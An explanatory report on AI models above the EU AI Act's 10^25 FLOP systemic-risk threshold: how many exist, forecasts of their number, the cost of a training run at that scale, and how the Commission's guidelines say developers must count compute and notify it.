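OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. About 27 months later, Epoch's total was 33, an average of 1.2 new models a month. Growth was slower at first, with only four such models in Epoch's data for 2023, from OpenAI, Google and Inflection AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch totals of 24 at the end of 2024 and 30 in mid-April 2025.

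These totals imply about 20 new models in 2024, or 1.7 a month, which is consistent with Epoch AI's reported average of roughly two a month. Another nine appeared in the first half of 2025, or 1.5 a month, six of them within two months in the spring. Epoch often adds models to its data some time after their release, so the apparent slowdown in 2025 may only reflect models it had not yet found.

The number of developers grew too, from three at the end of 2023 to 12 by mid-2025. Several of the new entrants were young companies such as Mistral AI and xAI.

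### The total since mid-2025

Epoch AI still gives 33 as the number of models on its list, which dates from mid-2025. Its *Our latest work* page shows ten publications between 4 November and 3 December 2026, none of which is a new count. Epoch keeps adding models to its main database, but filtering that database for compute above 10^25 FLOP would undercount the models, because eight of the 33 on the mid-2025 list have no compute figure and developers have become more secretive since.

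The European Commission could provide a better answer for models sold in the EU. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires it to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, but no such list seems to be public yet.

Grok 4, a mid-2025 model from xAI, is the clearest addition to Epoch AI's list of 33. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold, and describes it as the largest known training run. Adding it brings the total to at least 34 models.

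Two Chinese models of 2026 are the next strongest candidates, because their developers publish enough to estimate training compute with the 6 × N × D formula. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training fell just short of the threshold, but post-training almost certainly brought the total above it. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. It fine-tuned each specialist and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all of the specialists, so all of this training contributed to the final model.

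Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi website presents it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model summary in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that size, pre-training passes 10^25 FLOP once the model has processed 16 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^13 tokens

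K3's token count is unconfirmed, so the best guides are the amounts of text that Moonshot used for its previous model and that DeepSeek, its main Chinese rival, used. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Training K3 on the same amount would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, and training it on DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would have taken 2.1 × 10^25. Developers rarely train a much larger model on less text than its predecessor, so K3 has very probably crossed 10^25 FLOP.

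The evidence is thinner for the leading closed models. A commentator in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses from hardware trends that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, are sized for a run with 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4. On Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 2.1 to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP. One person's guess deserves little weight as a figure, but both models would still be above 10^25 FLOP if it were ten times too high. Adding them and the two Chinese models brings the total to 38.

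Developers have released several generations of models since then. Epoch AI placed o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above the threshold based on their performance and their developers' resources. By that standard, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra belong there too. They lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, and their developers had ample hardware. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, whereas a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars.

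It is harder to say how many separate models these releases represent. OpenAI sells models under names such as Luna and Sol, and outsiders don't know whether it built one on the other. AIAL encountered this problem in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, its review of the training-data summaries that the Act requires, and plans to treat the two as separate models in future. Under Epoch's rule, they would count as one if they share a base. A total for 2026 could therefore change considerably depending on how one counts a few product families.

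A rough extrapolation suggests how many models a full search might find. If new models had kept appearing at the average rate of 1.2 a month, the total would reach 55 by the end of 2026. It would reach 60 at the early 2025 rate of 1.5 a month, and 69 at the two a month that Epoch reports for 2024. Bertuzzi (2026) gave an estimate of a similar order in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, writing in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

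### Strong models that probably remain below

Some capable models were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, mostly because they activate few parameters for each token. Dividing 10^25 by six times the number of active parameters gives the number of tokens a model would have to process to reach the threshold in pre-training alone.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens used | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
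|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 or 16 billion | At least 104 trillion | Not confirmed | Probably below 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | Not confirmed | Probably above 10^25 |

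Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter of the threshold compute, so post-training would have to take about three times as much compute as pre-training to push it over. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, when allowed to reason at length, the model performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tasks. It does worse on tests of factual knowledge and on the most complex tasks that require acting over many steps. These are DeepSeek's own evaluations, and developers have some freedom to choose tests that suit their models.

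The successor, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has at most 16 billion active parameters. Before post-training, it matches the much larger V4-Pro on DeepSeek's internal tests, a result the company attributes partly to better selection of training data. The model is unlikely to have reached 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, because that would have required more than three times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

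American companies also sell smaller models alongside their flagships. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold because of their size, though the full-size versions are probably above it.

### What forecasters expected

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many models would pass fixed compute thresholds. Both rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which covers models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a great deal to train, or had clear historical importance. Models near the frontier usually qualify, but the database covers smaller ones less well, so the forecasts are more likely to undercount as the largest models move further above a threshold.

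Kumar and Manning start with the total supply of computing power and divide it among models:

1. They project the compute available for all AI work. They combine one forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth with a historical rate of 6.3-fold and give the lower figure three times the weight. The result is about 4.1-fold growth a year.
2. They assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
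3. They assume that the largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute, as the largest runs have done in most past years.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run accounted for 90% of the total.
5. They draw models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

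Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from investment in hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run, which together imply growth of 4.6-fold a year. It then assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year and that their sizes, relative to the largest, follow the historical distribution. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest grows more slowly, by 11% a year. Sampling from this distribution gives the projected number of models above any threshold.

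The table shows the median forecasts, with Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals in brackets. All figures are running totals.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
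| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 22 models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Each year adds more models than the last, but the percentage growth slows. The two forecasts for 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 agree, but both extend trends from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

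Epoch also modelled two less likely scenarios. If investment in the largest cluster stalls at about $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up, the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP would be 10 at the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investors come to expect widespread automation and fund a cluster costing about $1 trillion, the totals for the same dates would be 80 and 528.

### How the forecasts have held up

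Both teams tested their methods on past years before publishing. Kumar and Manning found that their 90% intervals contained all the observed counts from 2020 to 2023. For 2023, their median for models above 10^25 FLOP was four, which was correct. But they had built the model using data that included those years, so a good fit was likely. Their figure of 23 for the end of 2024, against Epoch's 24, is a somewhat better test, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model from the data.

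Epoch AI tested its forecasting model on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four compute thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These errors are fairly large, given that about 20 models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. Epoch ran the test on a simplified version that extended the compute trend directly, so it did not check the assumptions about investment.

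Model releases so far are consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP but don't confirm it. Epoch's count of 33 had passed the lower end of their 2025 range by the middle of that year. To reach their median of 77 by the end of 2026, developers would need to release 44 more models in the 18 months after that count, or 2.4 a month, which is faster than the average for any earlier year. Reaching the lower end of their 2026 range, 51, would require only one a month. The extrapolated totals of 55 to 69 are above that lower end but below the median, so the median looks somewhat high unless the pace has picked up since mid-2025.

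Epoch's figures put three known models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, which was the first in February 2025, then Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. That is well short of both median forecasts for the end of 2025, which were seven (Kumar and Manning) and ten (Epoch). The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch's notes give a range that starts at 5 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 would be a fourth if the hardware evidence is right, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would bring the total to six if the forum estimate is roughly correct. Six would be close to Kumar and Manning's median and below Epoch's. There is too little public information to test the forecasts for the end of 2026.

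The largest known training run has also gone unsurpassed for longer than the trend would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4, the largest model would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but Epoch still names Grok 4 as the largest.

One explanation is that developers chose to hold back. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to long and expensive runs. They had reason to be careful, because xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The other explanation is secrecy, since a developer that publishes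 neither parameters nor training time can pass 10^27 FLOP without outsiders noticing. Secrecy has probably become more important, because the leading companies' computing budgets have kept growing while they have disclosed less.

A pause at the frontier would have little effect on the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, because the largest training runs now use far more compute than that. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Over the same period, their median forecast for new models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 a year to 48, so most of the growth comes from models below a tenth of the largest run's compute.

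## What does it cost to train a model at this scale?

Renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million at late-2026 prices. The cost can range from $13 million to $56 million, depending on the rental contract and how efficiently the chips run. These figures cover only the final run. Developers also pay for staff and for earlier experiments, which often cost more than the final run.

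### The price of 10^25 operations

The hardware formula also works in reverse, from operations to chip-hours and then to a price. For Nvidia's H100, with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, 40% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour:

- 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 2.53 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.53 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 = 7.0 million chip-hours
- 7.0 million × $2 = $14 million

About 3,250 H100s could do this work in 90 days.

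Few customers could still rent an H100 for $2 an hour in late 2026. Long commitments get the lowest rates, but even one-year contracts had reached $2.35 by March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a reading of $2.95 for 28 November. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate to $4.50 in October. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists reserved blocks at Amazon's cloud service for $5.97.

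| H100 price per hour | Cost at 50% utilisation | At 40% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (common assumption) | $11 million | $14 million | $19 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March) | $13 million | $17 million | $22 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | $15 million | $19 million | $26 million |
| $2.95 (index, 28 November) | $17 million | $21 million | $28 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October) | $20 million | $25 million | $33 million |
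| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand) | $25 million | $32 million | $42 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved block) | $34 million | $42 million | $56 million |

A developer that needs thousands of chips for months would normally negotiate a contract, so the costs in the upper half of the table are more realistic.

Newer chips don't necessarily make training cheaper. Nvidia lists a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for its B200, 2.3 times that of the H100. But in late November the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as the H100, so at 40% utilisation the same run would cost about $29 million on B200s and $21 million on H100s. At Nebius's list prices, B200s would be cheaper, at about $26 million compared with $32 million for H100s. Developers can also train in 8-bit formats, which roughly double the peak speed of either chip, but the actual savings are smaller because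 some calculations need higher precision.

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pre-training because the model has to generate long answers to learn from, and generating text uses less of the chips' capacity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the 10^25 operations and ran at 10% utilisation while the rest ran at 40%, the cost at $2 an hour would rise from $14 million to $22 million, and reinforcement learning would account for half of it.

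### How the sum compares with official and company figures

The European Commission's figure of "tens of millions of Euros" fits most of the table but adds little independent support, since it comes from Epoch's 2024 research. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) presents that research in full. It estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, or about $19 million per 10^25 FLOP using Epoch's compute estimate.

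Anthropic's remarks provide a better check, at least for one model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Epoch AI estimated the model's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from test scores, independently of this remark. At $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, the training would cost about $50 million, which is a little more than "a few" tens of millions suggests but well within the error of the compute estimate. The similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be used as a check because Epoch derived that model's compute from the remark.

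### What a training cost includes

Figures for the same model can differ by a factor of 20 without contradicting one another. GPT-4 is the best-documented case:

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware and energy used up by the final run | $40 million |
| Renting the same chips for the final run | About $80 million |
| Hardware used up over the whole of development | $90 million |
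| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud prices were about twice as high on average across models, and the rental figure assumes the same ratio for GPT-4. A cloud company's price also has to cover its buildings, staff and profit.

The $40 million is an amortised cost. It charges the run only for the value that the chips lost while they were working on it, since the developer can use them again afterwards. Cottier and colleagues assume that better chips reduce the value of existing ones by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. Their formula treats the loss as a straight line over the short period of a run, at 0.14 × ln 10 = 32% of the starting value per year. With the hardware details reported for GPT-4, the calculation goes roughly like this:

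- $800 million ÷ 25,000 chips = $32,000 a chip, including its share of the servers and network
- after about two years on the market, $32,000 × 10^(−0.28) = $16,800
- 25,000 chips × 95 days = 6,500 chip-years
- 6,500 × $16,800 × 0.32 = $35 million, and energy accounts for most of the remainder

For the frontier models in the study, AI chips made up an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run. Other server parts took 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The estimates leave out data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data.

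Staff costs are included only in figures for the whole development of a model. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues attribute 29–49% of the total cost to research staff, including their shares in the company. This is a rough estimate based on the number of people credited in each paper (284 for GPT-4) and, for most of the models, an assumption that a typical contributor worked on it for a fifth of their time. More recent accounts suggest that spending on compute now exceeds spending on staff by a wider margin. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025 and $48 million on all its staff, according to figures that Epoch AI took from the company's stock-market prospectus.

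Experiments and failed runs are the hardest part to pin down. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu found a much larger gap when they compared final runs with everything a company spent on research compute over about a year:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
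| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares imply total spending of 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. Part of the difference arises because the company totals include basic research and models that were never released, while Cottier and colleagues count only the work towards one model. Denain and Wu also measure dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the gap in operations is probably smaller.

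### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.6 million. It reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. When DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention a month later, many commentators mistook this figure for the full cost of building a rival to the best American models and compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

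DeepSeek says in the report that the sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The $2 rate was notional. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $66 million to buy at the $32,000 a chip estimated for GPT-4's hardware. DeepSeek hasn't published its spending on experiments. If its final runs took the same share of research compute as at the three companies above, a $5.6 million run would imply total research compute spending of $25 million to $58 million.

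V3's training run was also smaller than those of many models people compared it with. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $17 million, which is close to the standard estimate for a run of that size on H100s. DeepSeek therefore paid an ordinary price for its computing, and its achievement was to get so much ability out of a run of this size.

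### Cheaper arithmetic, more expensive frontier models

Better chips make computation cheaper over the long run. At the rate Cottier and colleagues use, a dollar buys about 38% more computing each year (10^0.14 = 1.38), so the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run halves in a little over two years. Developers have used the savings, and a great deal of new money, to train larger models. Cottier and colleagues find that, among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, the hardware and energy cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

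The table's middle column applies the one-year H100 contract prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* to 7.0 million chip-hours. The last column applies the 2.4-fold growth rate to GPT-4's $40 million. Because one column uses rental prices and the other amortised costs, only the directions of the two trends are comparable.

| Date | Fixed run of 10^25 FLOP | Largest run, on trend |
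|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $19–24 million | $40 million |
| Early 2024 | $18–22 million | About $100 million |
| Early 2025 | $13–15 million | About $230 million |
| March 2026 | $14–19 million | About $550 million |

The fixed run became more expensive again in 2026 because demand for chips outgrew supply. By the autumn, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200, according to an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Contract prices for Nvidia's newest chips fell by 10% in November, but this may not help developers who want to train models. In IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk says prices are falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large groups with fast networks.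 He gave no figures, and his company rents chips itself. If he is right, a developer could still use a smaller group for a 10^25 FLOP run, but the run would take two months or more and the group would need a fast enough network.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fits their trend. Renting H100s at $2 an hour for that much computation would cost $700 million. The amortised cost would be perhaps $350 million, compared with the trend's figure of about $310 million for mid-2025. Cottier and colleagues also cite Amodei, who expected costs to rise faster and said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all its released models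 together.

The leading developers rarely publish the cost of a single run, so the newest figures are company totals. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If final runs took a tenth of that $5.93 billion, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $600 million in six months, spread over an unknown number of models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing four-fold a year at Anthropic and three-fold at OpenAI. Both rates exceed the 2.4-fold trend for single runs, but they include the cost of serving customers.

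### Who can afford to cross the line

A run of 10^25 FLOP is now a minor expense for the largest developers, which could train many models above the threshold each year. At $21 million, such a run would cost about as much as Anthropic spent every 15 hours on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Smaller companies can also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if they have investors willing to pay for a research programme as well as the final run. Z.ai has two models on Epoch's list, although its research compute for a whole year cost only about half a per cent of what Anthropic now spends on compute annually. Renting chips lowers the barrier further, because buying the 3,250 needed for a 90-day run would cost over $100 million at GPT-4's $32,000 a chip. Most universities and small firms still can't afford to rent that many, and developers with enough money may not find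 chips available. SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out in early 2026.

Companies behind the frontier may need to spend less on experiments, because they can learn from published methods, copy proven designs, or train on the output of stronger models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their three companies. MiniMax put the largest share of its research compute into final runs, which fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. If followers do save on experiments, more developers will be able to afford a model above 10^25 FLOP, while the cost of the largest runs will keep the frontier to a handful of companies. Any developer that trains a model above this threshold and sells it in the EU also has to pay to comply with the Act's extra duties.

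## How must a developer count its compute and notify the Commission?

A developer must add up nearly all the computation that made its model more capable. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which it often knows before training begins. Developers have records that outside researchers lack, so their main difficulty is deciding which computation to count.

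### What belongs in the total

Article 51 refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. According to Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this covers computation for work intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Training methods change too quickly for a complete list, so the Commission set a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then gave examples on each side:

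| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights (parameter values) the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
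| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something, including failed ones | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

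The guidelines matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission doesn't seem to have revised them. In May 2026, its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 text. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for the guidelines, in April and July 2026, but the rules it describes match the 2025 text, so both dates are probably mistakes.

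If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. If it abandons the experiment and trains on none of them, it counts none of that computation.

Merging models can add far more to a developer's compute count than distilling them. A developer that averages the weights of two models must count the training of both. If it instead trains a new model on their private outputs, it counts the computation that produced the outputs but not the training of the two original models, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train and then generated a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so the smaller model's total rises by only 2 × (2 ×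 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can therefore transfer much of the ability of a model far above the threshold to one that stays well below it.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data from the compute count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Under this exemption, a developer just above the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data, although its competitors could then train on the data too.

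Recital 111 mentions only computation "prior to deployment", which leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts. The Commission tells developers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues while the model is on the market, so it apparently intends to count later training too. An update could then push a model over the threshold, though the developer could object based on the recital's wording.

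The Commission uses a narrower measure for general-purpose models without systemic risk, including for the 10^23 FLOP test. It counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, so it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Reinforcement learning

The guidelines never mention reinforcement learning by name, even though it makes up a growing share of training. Its status depends on how the other rules apply to each step:

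| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Counts expressly |
| Generating the answers from which the model learns | Very probably counts |
| Running a reward model to score those answers | Probably counts, but no specific rule covers it |
| Training the reward model | Expressly excluded |

The compute used to generate the answers very probably counts, because the answers fit the European Commission's description of synthetic data as training data that algorithms produce, and developers rarely publish them. The answers also contribute to the model's capabilities, which is enough under the general rule. The same argument applies to scoring, since the model can't learn from an answer without a score. But a developer could reply that because the Commission exempts the training of reward models, it must have meant to exempt their use too.

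Whether a developer counts the computation used to generate answers makes a big difference to the total. A developer performs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and another 6 to train on it. If it trains on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the computation. If it trains on only one answer in ten, it performs 20 operations to generate answers for every 6 to train on them, so leaving out generation would cut the count by more than three quarters.

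Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the threshold may depend on these details. Its pre-training used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP less than the threshold, and training the specialist models that it then learned to imitate probably brought the actual total above 10^25. But those specialists appear to count legally as parent models in distillation, whose training compute DeepSeek can leave out.

The guidelines apply this exclusion "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it seems to cover specialists built from the same base. But the phrase may only prevent developers from counting the same training twice. If the exclusion applies, DeepSeek would only have to count the final imitation stage, any other direct training of the final model and the private data used along the way. Nothing DeepSeek has published shows whether these add up to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so V4-Pro's legal status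 is less certain than its actual compute.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to pre-train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that would take 6 × 10^11 × (1.4 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 16% below the threshold.

Some of the 14 trillion tokens are synthetic. To make them, the developer has another model of the same size write 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^24 FLOP, and keeps the best tenth. Reinforcement learning takes another 10^24 FLOP. The developer also trains a reward model, evaluates its work and runs experiments that fail.

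| Computation | FLOP | Counted? | Legal total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Training the reward model | 1 × 10^23 | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Evaluations | 2 × 10^23 | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | 1.04 × 10^25 |

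The model's total compute is 4% above the threshold, although pre-training alone is clearly below it. The total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, if the developer could leave out discarded samples and count only the tenth of the synthetic text that it kept. The doubts about reinforcement learning don't change the result. If the developer trained on every answer, generating the answers took a quarter of the 10^24 FLOP used for reinforcement learning, and the total without that quarter is still 1.015 × 10^25 FLOP.

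### How accurate the count must be

Developers may use any method to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Outsiders can't estimate the compute of most closed models nearly that accurately. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

For the example model, a 30% margin either way gives a range of 7.3 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission bases the duty to notify on the estimate itself, so this developer must notify even though the true total may be below 10^25. Another developer with an honest estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 would not have to notify yet, although its true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25. Developers close to the threshold therefore have some room to choose assumptions that keep their estimates below it, and the Commission would need their records to find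 out whether they had done so.

The guidelines suggest the same two approaches for counting compute that outsiders use, one based on hardware and one on the model's design. All operations count equally, whatever the number format, so training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers saves money but doesn't change the FLOP total.

A developer that uses the hardware method can subtract repeated calculations, which are exempt. To save memory, training software may discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when it needs them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. Unless the developer subtracts the extra 2, its total will be a third too high.

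### Later versions of the same model

Companies release new versions far more often than they repeat pre-training. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. Anything the same developer then builds on that run, or has someone build on its behalf, legally counts as the same model, whether it is built before or after release.

The European Commission says developers often train a released model substantially further and sell the result under a new name. It has not found a good way to separate major changes from minor ones, so for now it counts every version from one pre-training run as one model, which at least gives developers legal certainty.

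The rule also affects deadlines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. A version released in late 2026 can also get this extra time if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of those older models. This gives developers a small incentive to keep building on an old base, although competing with newer models would become harder.

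It is unclear how to count compute when a model branches, because the guidelines don't address this case. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, then makes one version for coding and another for conversation, using a further 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on each. Each version took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the two together took 1.1 × 10^25. If they count as one model, their combined compute would put it over the threshold. But training for conversation contributed nothing to the coding version, so the general rule on capabilities suggests counting the versions separately.

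### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. A company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number applies:

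| What the modifier knows | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute, at least roughly | One third of that amount |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Only that the original is an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

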